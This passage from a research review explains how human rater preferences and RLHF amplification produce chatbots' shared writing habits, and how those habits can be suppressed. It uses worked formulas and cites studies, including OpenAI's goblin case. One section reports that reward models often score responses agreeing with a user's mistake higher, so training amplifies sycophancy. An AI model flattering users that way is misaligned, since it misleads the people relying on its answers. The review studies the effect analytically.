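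On average across the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the version that exaggerated a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36). Models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39% of cases overall, and reward models' choices differed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness.

List structure was the exception, because people chose it about as often as the reward models did. Layout therefore has better evidence of a real human preference than any other feature of the house style. The preference appears in PRISM, on Chatbot Arena and in a controlled experiment.

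A reward model can learn a preference for jargon that people don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of responses from their reward models' training data. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers added jargon to an otherwise unchanged answer, people tended to reject the version with jargon. In ordinary data, technical terms often come with expert knowledge, and raters may have been rewarding the knowledge. A reward model trained only on their choices can learn to reward the terms instead.

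Phrases such as "rather than" or "crucial" could be more common in chosen responses because careful answers happen to use them, and a reward model could then give higher scores to any answer that contains them. A language model would then learn the style from raters who had no preference for it.

### Four explanations of the preference

Where people do prefer some part of the style, there are at least four possible reasons, and they lead to different predictions.

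Raters may simply like the style. If so, they should still prefer it when they have plenty of time and can see that the content is the same, and they should usually prefer more of it to less. People's choice of lists fits this explanation well. So does *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), in which raters compared scientific texts with versions that a model had been asked to improve. They tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting, even though they expressed negative attitudes to AI writing. On trustworthiness and authenticity, some clearly favoured the human text and others the model's. But the edits changed many things at once, and a text can become clearer without becoming more like a chatbot's. The results for "nuanced" and for jargon fit this explanation poorly.

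Raters may also use the style as a quick sign of quality. Checking a medical claim takes much longer than noticing that a paragraph sounds professional. Lambert writes in *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that companies often pay training-data creators per item, which rewards moving on quickly. If raters do use the style as a shortcut, their preference for it should be strongest when they are hurried or know little about the subject, and should shrink when they have the time and knowledge to check.

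Several findings fit that. Participants in PRISM perceived longer answers as more factual, and Hosking and colleagues' raters trusted assertive answers too much. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), ordinary readers preferred models' imitations of acclaimed authors to imitations by trained human writers, while expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. The experts came to prefer the models' prose once the researchers had fine-tuned the models on those authors' books, so they were not objecting to machine writing as such. But experts may just have different tastes, and none of these studies varied how much time raters had.

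Juzek and Ward's experiment is a poor test of this explanation because it excluded hurried ratings, and hurried raters should rely most on a few impressive words. Juzek and Ward removed ratings that people made too quickly to have read the texts, and removed everyone who did this five or more times. That is sensible in most experiments, but real raters under pressure might have shown a larger preference than 52.4%.

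### The dialect hypothesis

A third explanation is that raters favour words common in their local English. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT uses "delve" because the word is common in the English of its African raters, particularly in Nigeria, though it seems strange to some users. If he is right, African raters should favour such words more than raters elsewhere do, and the words should be more common in their local English than in English elsewhere.

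Juzek and Ward found no such difference when they compared national varieties, but they used the International Corpus of English, in which most national samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" occurs about once per million words on Wikipedia and about twice per million in a large collection of news and transcripts. A national sample would therefore contain one or two examples on average, or three to six if the country used the word three times as often. Their result makes a very large difference unlikely, but they could easily have missed a moderate one.

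*AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) identified words that models add when they rephrase research abstracts, then measured how common they were in abstracts from before language models were widespread. Authors from different countries already used these words at different rates, even within one discipline. This makes a regional influence possible, but it does not show that the countries where companies hire raters are the ones that favour these words.

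The rating experiments are also inconclusive. Juzek and Ward's mostly African participants slightly preferred the model-favoured words, as the hypothesis predicts, but the study had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Their earlier participants, in India, disliked "delve", though by then many people may have known it as a sign of ChatGPT. Showing the same pairs of abstracts to people in Lagos, Delhi and London would be a much better test.

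Regional dialect could explain at most some of the vocabulary. Native English speakers gave assertive answers higher ratings, and people in the United States and Britain liked lists.

Juzek and Ward also suggest age as a factor. Nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, and raters tend to be young. Their preferences could reflect an ordinary change in English between generations, which the models then speed up. If so, younger people should favour the words more than older people from the same country. The participants had an average age of 30, but Juzek and Ward do not report whether age affected their choices.

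### Familiarity and what pairs leave out

Finally, raters may favour text that is familiar and easy to read. They would then prefer common phrases and predictable structures, whatever their source, and even a small bias of this kind could build up during training. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes an experiment in which people preferred poems by language models to poems by humans because the models' poems were more straightforward and accessible.

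Familiarity explains the preference for lists and stock phrases better than it explains the preference for certain words. "Delve" appeared less than once per million words in biomedical abstracts from 2020, so hardly any reader can have come to like it by seeing it often there. If exposure made words more appealing, readers should also have come to like "nuanced" and "delve" more as chatbots spread. The experiments suggest the opposite, perhaps because people had learned to associate these words with AI.

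More than one of these explanations can be true, and the same rater might enjoy a list, trust a confident tone and barely notice "furthermore". Asking raters what they value would not necessarily show what they reward. PRISM's participants said beforehand which qualities mattered to them, but those who called a quality important did not give reliably more weight to the text features meant to measure it. Their comments about particular answers were more informative, as participants who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

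Preference data are also limited because a pair of responses can reveal a preference only about something that differs between them. If two chatbots both end their answers with a tricolon, the rater has to choose an answer with a tricolon, and the choice doesn't show whether a plain ending would have been better. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its method for describing such datasets, which separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express.

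As chatbots come to share more habits, comparing their responses will reveal less about whether people like those habits. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing responses, as they have done for lists, jargon and "rather than". None of the experiments described here did this for tricolons, participial clauses or nominalizations, so raters may reward these features, dislike them or not notice them.

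## How a slight preference becomes a strong habit and spreads

Researchers have measured only small preferences for wording. Juzek and Ward's participants chose the abstract with more model-favoured words 52.4% of the time, yet "underscore" became about 29 times as frequent in Llama's writing after post-training. A small preference can lead to a large change because preference training moves the model towards whatever scores higher, rather than matching the rate at which raters choose it. How far the model moves depends heavily on a setting that the developer picks.

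### From votes to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two scores into a chance of winning. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred by a rater. A's chance rises to 73% if it leads by 1 point and to 88% if it leads by 2. Lambert explains that training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

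Imagine many pairs in which one response has some feature, the other lacks it, and they are otherwise equally good. If the response with the feature wins 52.4% of the time, the best-fitting lead is the one that makes the formula equal 52.4%:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.524 ÷ 0.476) ≈ 0.096

### From scores to frequencies

RLHF then trains the language model to maximize

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

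KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, which is usually the model after SFT. Without the KL penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the highest-scoring response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only opposes this pressure, so developers have to tune it. A lower β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

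The effect on a single feature follows from a short calculation. Let the feature add Δ to a response's score, and let q and p be the shares of responses that contain it before and after training. The part of the objective that depends on p is

pΔ − β × [p ln(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))]

Raising p slightly earns reward at the rate Δ. It also increases the penalty at a rate of β times the difference between the log-odds of p and the log-odds of q. Training gains nothing more once these two rates are equal, which happens when

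p ÷ (1 − p) = q ÷ (1 − q) × exp(Δ ÷ β)

So the odds of the feature grow by a factor of exp(Δ ÷ β). The same reasoning applied to every possible response *y* gives the general optimum:

trained probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum without computing the rewards separately. For the lead of 0.096, the results are:

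| β | Odds multiplied by | From 1% of responses | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% | 22.5% | 72.3% |
| 0.03 | 24.6 | 19.9% | 73.2% | 96.1% |

At β = 1, a model that starts with the feature in half its responses ends up with it in 52.4%, matching the raters' preference. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the raters' odds of 1.10 to the tenth power, which multiplies the model's odds of using the feature by about 2.6. At β = 0.03, the exponent is about 33, enough to take a feature from 1% of responses to about 20%.

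Developers use values in this range. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, gives 0.04 as the original setting in TRL, an open training library, and treats it as a strong penalty. At that value, the feature would rise from 1% to 10%. But the effect of β depends on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β. The settings used for the major chatbots are not public.

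### What the calculation leaves out

The 52.4% figure is uncertain. If the true figure is 50%, the feature would stay at 1%, but if it is 55%, the feature would rise to 7% at β = 0.1 and to 89% at β = 0.03. Amplification makes the outcome very sensitive to differences that a rating experiment can barely detect.

The calculation also assumes that the feature adds the same amount to the reward of every response that contains it. Real features occur alongside other qualities that affect the reward, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition that allows for this. The condition compares the average of exp(r ÷ β) over the starting model's responses that contain the feature with the average over those that don't. Training multiplies the odds of the feature by the ratio of the first average to the second, so the feature becomes more common exactly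 when the first average is higher.

At a low β, the few highest-scoring responses dominate these averages. Suppose a chatbot's replies without a tricolon all score 0.1. Of its replies with one, nine in ten score 0 and one in ten scores 0.5, for a lower average of 0.05. At β = 1, training makes tricolons slightly rarer, but at β = 0.1 it multiplies their odds by almost six. Tricolons become more common at the low β because some of the best replies contain them, whether or not they made those replies better.

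Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of such changes on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they collected 64 responses that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with open reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several new responses to each prompt and selected the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more responses, the selected response agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. The theory covers any yes-or-no feature, but the experiment did not include features of style.

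Preference training of this kind multiplies the odds that a feature appears, so it cannot introduce a feature whose odds start at zero. It therefore depends on the features the model learned in pre-training and SFT.

Finally, real training only approximates the optimum. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited preference data and a model that can represent any set of probabilities. Training usually stops before reaching the optimum, which would make the change smaller. It can also overshoot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent the ideal mixture of responses, a low β pushes it towards a narrow set of high-scoring ones instead.

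### A planted preference and two real ones

Researchers can measure how much training amplifies a bias by training a model on votes whose bias they know. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) did this with first names, which have nothing to do with a response's quality. They took pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and signed each one with a name that earlier studies had classed by gender and race. Sixty simulated annotators then voted, most of them with a built-in preference for certain names.

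When two responses differed only in the name, the one with a name classed as Black won about twice as often as the other. After DPO, a small Qwen model signed with such names 99.1% of the time, up from 51.7%, which is about a hundredfold increase in the odds. The share of names classed as female rose from 49.8% to 96.4%.

Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators. The annotators favoured length and markdown almost equally, but only length clearly increased after training.

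| Feature | Share of votes won | Qwen, before and after DPO | Llama, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 73% | 289 to 385 tokens | 310 to 378 tokens |
| Markdown | 73% | 58% to 62% of answers | 56% to 57% of answers |

The small increases in markdown are within the variation between training runs. If the whole preference counts as a reward for markdown itself, the formula predicts far too large an increase. Even at β = 1, it predicts that Qwen's use of markdown would rise from 58% to 79%.

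One likely reason is that formatted answers were also better or longer, so the model could gain most of the reward without adding any formatting. There is some evidence for this. When Ferrara and colleagues trained Qwen with a method that penalizes length, using the strength its inventors recommend, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the markdown rate rose to 70%. They interpret this as pressure moving from length to formatting.

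They also prove that votes alone cannot show whether a feature makes answers better or every annotator shares the same bias towards it, because both would produce identical votes. A reward model trained on those votes therefore cannot distinguish a shared taste for polished prose from real quality.

### When raters favour familiar text

A preference for familiar text could act on all wording at once. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its probability under a base model, and they split the reward into two parts:

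r(y) = true quality of y + α × ln(base probability of y)

If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good responses. Putting this reward into the optimum, with the base model as the starting model, gives

trained probability of y ∝ (base probability of y)^(1 + α ÷ β) × exp(true quality of y ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Only the first factor differs among equally good responses. Its exponent is greater than 1, so likely responses become more likely and unlikely ones become rarer. If a base model completes "Time is a" with "river" 60% of the time, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 10%, an exponent of 2 changes the shares to 78%, 20% and 2%.

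*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The estimate is 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base does. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful (1.42 to 1.47 times higher odds). This preference is much stronger than the 52.4% for model-favoured words.

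The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. The two are equal only when the response is a single token. For a 100-token response, the same preference corresponds to an α of 0.0057. At β = 0.1, that gives an exponent of about 1.06, whereas 0.57 would give 6.7 and raise "river" to 99%.

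Even an exponent that close to 1 can matter, because long responses differ enormously in probability. If two responses were equally good but one was one standard deviation more typical, the odds of getting that one rather than the other would increase by a factor of 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized explanation may be both more probable and more useful than a muddled one with the same facts, so part of the estimate may reflect a reasonable preference for clarity.

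Typicality bias explains repetition better than it explains the whole style. It would make a model repeat the same metaphor. But sharpening a distribution mostly makes already common outputs more likely, and Llama's base model rarely used words such as "underscore".

A model that repeats itself can still produce alternatives. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, variety in creative writing rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. Asking for several responses without probabilities also increased variety, but by less. For poems, the average diversity score was 11.4 with an ordinary request, 18.3 with a request for several poems and 21.9 when the request also asked for probabilities.

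*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can contain the bias. Collecting more votes therefore wouldn't remove it. The paper also finds that after SFT, a model's output can be less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and the data.

### OpenAI's goblins

Outsiders can rarely trace how a habit develops during a commercial chatbot's training. The best record is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), which explains why ChatGPT had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

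The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the chatbot was oddly familiar with them, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to check for it too. Its use had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time, and the company began searching seriously for a cause only when GPT-5.4 used such words much more often.

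Staff then found that the creatures were concentrated in responses written with "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its instructions called for playful language and no self-seriousness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, the word appeared about 78 times as often in a Nerdy response as in other responses.

The instructions explained some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This figure is a share of datasets, not the size of the score difference, so it can't be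 used in the formula.

The habit then spread to prompts without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 10 to 50 per 10,000 responses with the instructions, they might have risen from 0.2 to 1 without them. Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy instructions, and in the ideal optimum each prompt has its own responses and rewards, so responses to other prompts should not have changed. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt can change its responses to others.

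The habit passed to later models through reused training text. Developers often use a model's outputs from reinforcement learning as SFT examples. Some of these outputs mentioned goblins, and training on them made the next model more likely to use the word. When staff searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

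OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex to avoid these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

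The case makes it more plausible that other habits began the same way. The developers wanted playfulness, but their reward also favoured a word they hadn't asked for. A reward for careful or professional answers could likewise favour "rather than" or "crucial", and the habit could then spread to casual conversations where it has no purpose. The case also shows that a habit can outlast the reward that encouraged it.

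The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. OpenAI reported percentages without the underlying counts. It also didn't describe a model trained without the Nerdy reward or one trained without the creature examples, so we don't know how much each contributed. The word "goblin" was unusually easy to trace because it is rare and most of its uses came from one personality. Participial clauses are harder to trace because they are common and many different rewards could favour them. A mistake in one company's reward also can't explain the long words and noun-heavy grammar that nearly all models share.

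### From one company's models to another's

Models from different companies could develop the same habit independently, because they learn from similar web text and their raters may have similar tastes. *Verbalized Sampling* provides some evidence of this from five base models made by Google, Alibaba and Meta. Across four preference datasets, the models gave a higher probability to the response that raters had preferred between 51.6% and 61.7% of the time. If raters reward what is typical, training would push all three companies' models in a similar direction. However, this test did not control for correctness, so the preferred responses may simply have been better.

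Habits could also pass from one company to another through shared preference data. In the signature experiment, Ferrara and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on the same votes. The models differ in size and origin, but both used the favoured names in 96% to 99% of their signatures. Any model trained on a public dataset such as UltraFeedback picks up that dataset's biases in the same way. The companies behind the largest chatbots keep their preference data private, so nobody outside knows how much their data overlap.

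Without a shared reward, training runs that start from the same model can produce very different behaviour. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, ran reinforcement learning 60 times on one small Qwen model, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9. The resulting models included one that professed love for the universe, one that wrote like a loyal Party member and one that wrote hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and letting a model set its own reward is an extreme case.

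Language models that act as judges may also spread stylistic preferences. A well-known prompt that Lambert reprints tells the judge to consider depth, creativity and level of detail but ignore length, which is hard to do. The judge often comes from a different company than the model being trained. For example, an OpenAI model rated the preference data for the Allen Institute's Tülu 3, so the OpenAI model's preferences entered Tülu 3's training.

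An LLM judge's preferences can be much stronger than people's. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version of an answer with bold type 89.5% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of 2.14 points, 22 times the 0.096 lead in the human experiment. Every developer who used that judge would have received the same strong push towards bold. It is less certain that the push changes a model's habits, since neither the slight preference for "rather than" in Tülu 3's data nor the stronger one for markdown in MultiPref had a clear effect.

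A habit spreads most directly when one company uses text from another company's model as SFT examples. The goblins show that a distinctive word can get into a later model's SFT data through model-written text, and that process doesn't require both models to have the same owner.

For the major commercial chatbots, the evidence of such copying is indirect. When Sun and colleagues' classifier had to assign Grok's responses to other chatbots, it labeled most of them as ChatGPT's. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT's text, but similar raters or web data might have produced the same result. Copying also can't have spread every tell, since about two-thirds of those in Graphite's study belonged to a single family of models.

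Unusual words could help distinguish copying from shared taste. If another company trained on GPT-5.4's answers, its next model should mention goblins, and perhaps raccoons and pigeons, more often than its previous one did. Raters at two companies might both enjoy playful writing, but they would be unlikely to independently choose the same list of animals.

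## What happens when the style is suppressed

Trying to remove a habit from a model can also help explain the habit. If a one-line instruction removes it, the model could already write differently and the habit is only its default. If removing one phrase makes another more common, training may have favoured something that both phrases do. These experiments can't show which stage of training introduced a habit, because later training can remove it regardless of where it came from.

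### A one-line instruction

Boggia had three sizes of Claude write 72 texts in Italian. Each model wrote on four topics in each of three genres, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt plus an instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the Italian forms of "not X but Y" and "It is not X. It is Y."

| Genre | Uses per 10,000 words, neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | p |
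|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The drop in promotional text could easily be chance, but the other two drops are large. They are evidence against the explanation that models use antithesis because they write one token at a time and, unable to delete anything, have to correct themselves in the text. With the instruction, the two larger models still wrote one token at a time but stopped using antithesis completely.

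Boggia puts the human rate of antithesis in Italian at about 14 per 10,000 words for oratory and 12 for argument, and concludes that the instruction brings the models back to roughly that level. But the models' rate is an average of three. The two larger models fell to zero, while the smallest only about halved its rate. If all three wrote similar amounts, the smallest still used antithesis about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches and 52 in essays, so none of them wrote at the human rate.

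Boggia's instruction spelled out what to avoid, and vaguer instructions may not work. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) told 20 models to avoid clichéd names in their stories. Names became slightly more repetitive in 13 of the models, though the average change was not significant. Giving each model a list of its 20 most common names to avoid reduced repetition substantially.

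Boggia tried two other methods that need no training. Picking the best of six answers reduced antithesis from 59.9 to 20.9 uses per 10,000 words, and asking the model to rewrite its draft using affirmative statements removed the antithesis. These tests used only two prompts per genre.

### An adapter with adjustable strength

Boggia also trained the change into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). This method leaves the model's original weights W alone and learns a small correction to them, the product of two narrow matrices B and A:

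adjusted weights = W + α × BA

The user can change α after training. At 0 the adapter is off, and at 1 it has its full effect.

The training data were pairs of responses with the same content, one full of emphatic corrections and one plain. Boggia first ran DPO on 570 pairs. The model learned to rank the plain responses higher, but antithesis in its own writing rose from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words. DPO rewards only the gap in probability between two responses, so a model can do well on the pairs without becoming likely to write the plain version itself. Boggia then used SFT on the plain responses from 797 pairs, and the rate fell from 75.4 to 1.7. The SFT run also used more data and a larger adapter, so the difference in results may not be due to the training method alone. Still, if a few hundred plain examples can nearly remove antithesis, it is more plausible that SFT examples written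 by chatbots could introduce it.

Boggia then varied α:

| α | Oratory | Promotional text | Argumentative essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

In essays, α = 0.75 almost exactly matched Boggia's human rate. Speeches passed the human rate between 0.25 and 0.5, while promotional text got worse before it improved, so no single setting suits every genre. Each figure comes from only 12 texts. Boggia read some of the output and found it coherent, but did not measure whether the adapter changed the meaning.

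### Matching the human rate

Boggia argues that developers should aim for the human rate in each genre instead of zero, since a contrast can clarify an argument or correct a real misunderstanding. A flourish that suits a keynote speech would grate in a hospital discharge summary. *SlopBench* (2026), which scores models on repetitive writing, gives another reason to treat genres separately: the ranking of the models changes with the kind of writing.

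The target is therefore an Epanorthosis Index of 1 in every genre. Boggia proposes measuring a model's distance from this target by averaging the absolute value of the logarithm of the index across genres. Claude's average for the seven English genres described earlier is about 0.63, so its rate typically differed from the human rate by a factor of 1.9. A model that never used antithesis in one of the genres would have an infinitely bad score, because the logarithm falls without limit as the index approaches zero.

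A target like this requires an accurate human rate, and Boggia's Italian rates are rough. The rate for argument comes from a single author, Beccaria. The counting program also overcounts antithesis much more in human text than in model text. If the error rates from Boggia's hand check apply here, the true human rate in essays is about 2 per 10,000 words, and the adapter setting that seemed to match it produces about 10 per 10,000.

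Matching the human rate also wouldn't ensure that each contrast has a purpose. More than half of the Mandarin contrasts that Peng and colleagues examined were correct but unnecessary, and a model could use fewer contrasts without lowering that proportion. In informal answers, where Claude seemed to use antithesis less than people do, matching the human rate would mean adding more, and it's hard to see how that would help readers.

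### Banning phrases and training them away

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that remove thousands of phrases at once. The tools first have a model write 2,000 pieces of fiction, then list the words and phrases it uses far more often than people do. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people did.

The simplest way to ban a phrase is to forbid its first token, but this also blocks other words. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", the ban removes every word that starts with that token. The Antislop sampler instead waits until a whole banned phrase has appeared. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less probable and chooses again. A setting *s* between 0 and 1 determines the strength of the ban:

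new probability = old probability × 10^(−10*s*)

A weak ban still lets the model use a banned word when the alternatives are much less likely. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 at some point. With *s* = 0.2, this falls to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The sampler ignores candidates less than a tenth as probable as the best one, so it keeps "tapestry".

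A full ban removed every listed phrase without lowering GPT-5's scores for writing quality. It also removed every case of "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen model. But backing up to avoid banned phrases reduced output per second by 69% with 1,000 phrases banned and by 96% with 8,000.

To avoid this drawback, Paech and colleagues trained the bans into the model with a method called Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example contains the text leading up to a banned phrase, the token to avoid, and several good alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the token to avoid might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya". Training makes the alternatives more likely than the unwanted token but, unlike DPO, stops once they lead by a set margin. It also penalizes changes to the scores of other tokens. The table compares the two methods on Gemma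 with 8,000 banned phrases.

| Version | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality (of 100) | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| After FTPO | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| After DPO | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Forbidding first tokens was worse than either method, with a quality score of 28. With 2,000 banned phrases, FTPO removed 92% of them and left writing quality intact, but Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. Llama 3.3 70B was harder to change. The researchers had to restrict training to its final layer to avoid damaging it, and FTPO then removed only 66%.

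Language models assigned all the quality scores, and they can have strong stylistic preferences. Paech and colleagues call for repeating the test with human raters and for testing beyond creative writing, which supplied their list of overused phrases.

### An entropy penalty during pre-training

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* tries to prevent the style during pre-training. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The preprint adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low entropy, so the model gains from keeping more options open:

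loss = prediction error − λ × entropy

The study trained four 410-million-parameter models from scratch on part of The Pile, using a different λ for each, and compared their use of 24 features with The Pile's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts real text, so lower is better.

| λ | Average feature ratio (1 matches The Pile) | Perplexity | Share of four-word sequences that differ |
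|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 54 | 41% |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239 | 70% |
| 5 | 0.78 | 787 | 80% |

The preprint recommends λ = 5 for its variety and argues that perplexity is separate from quality. But no reader judged the output, and a model that picked words at random would also produce great variety. A perplexity of 787 means the model had become very bad at predicting English. The weakest penalty came closest to The Pile's average and did little harm.

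Even the reported improvement at λ = 5 is doubtful. Without the penalty, the model used "landscape" at 19 times The Pile's rate. That word alone would add 0.79 to an average over 24 features, yet the reported average is only 0.63. Averaging the preprint's ratios for individual features gives about 1.09 without the penalty and 0.64 at λ = 5. Since a ratio of 1 means the model matches The Pile, the penalty would have moved the model further from it. An average near 1 can also hide large errors in both directions. At λ = 5, the model used "robust" at 4.6 times The Pile's rate and never used ten of the features.

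None of the four models went through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would keep the house style out of a chatbot. Boggia's adapter and FTPO both removed parts of the style through fine-tuning, although the preprint claims that fine-tuning cannot fix it.

### Whether a removed habit returns in another form

A character in a story usually needs a name, so a model that can't use its favourite has to pick another. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the chance that two characters chosen at random from a model's stories share a name. They separated the names that a model already overused from all the others:

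| Method | Shared name was already overused | Shared name was another | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on the top 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Running count of names | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Under the ban, new favourites appeared, such as "Hemlock" in Gemma's stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect, because squeezing one part of a balloon makes another swell. Only about a sixth of the repetition that the ban removed came back, but the replacements were often strange. In English stories, the share of characters whose first name appears in official US records fell from 52% to 20%. A version of Gemma trained with FTPO also showed the balloon effect, avoiding the names on its list while using others more often.

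The paper's own method, in the last row, has the model write a story with placeholders for the characters' names and then suggest five sets of names. A program rejects any set containing a name already given to 2% of the characters in earlier stories, including names the model has newly begun to overuse. This kept 44% of the English names realistic but used 3.3 times as many tokens.

Unlike a name, a contrast is something a writer can often leave out. Zamaraeva and colleagues nevertheless predict that if "rather than" were suppressed, another form would take over its function. Their evidence comes from a process in which models wrote papers from 2019 titles and abstracts, GPT-4o reviewed the papers, and each model then revised its own.

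| Model | "Rather than" per 1,000 words, draft to revision | "X, not Y" per 1,000 words, draft to revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 to 1.98 | 0.22 to 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 to 1.84 | 1.23 to 1.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 to 1.08 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.10 to 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 to 0.91 | 0.07 to 0.32 |

Only GPT-6 Sol's figures suggest that it replaced one form with the other. When the Claude models removed "rather than" from a sentence, they used another contrast in its place in 29 of 158 cases. Most of the added "X, not Y" contrasts were in new sentences.

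The review may explain many of these additions. A model told that it has overclaimed can respond by saying what its results are not. The researchers sampled uses of "rather than" in the papers, and the share that disavowed a stronger claim rose from 11% in drafts to 23% in revisions for Claude, and from 6% to 26% for GPT-6 Sol. If the contrasts come from a habit of displaying caution, banning one phrase would leave that habit in place. Removing the reward behind the habit, as OpenAI did with goblins, might work better.

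Claude Opus 5.5 likewise stopped using em dashes but had nearly as many tells as its predecessor. Many other things changed between the two models, so this doesn't show that new tells replaced the em dash.

Nobody has tested the prediction about "rather than" directly, since none of the prompts for these papers mentioned contrasts. Boggia and Paech and colleagues suppressed antithesis, but they counted only the forms they had targeted, so they would have missed any other forms that replaced them. A better test would ban "rather than" alone and count every other kind of contrast before and after the ban.

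## Whether the style makes claims and arguments more convincing

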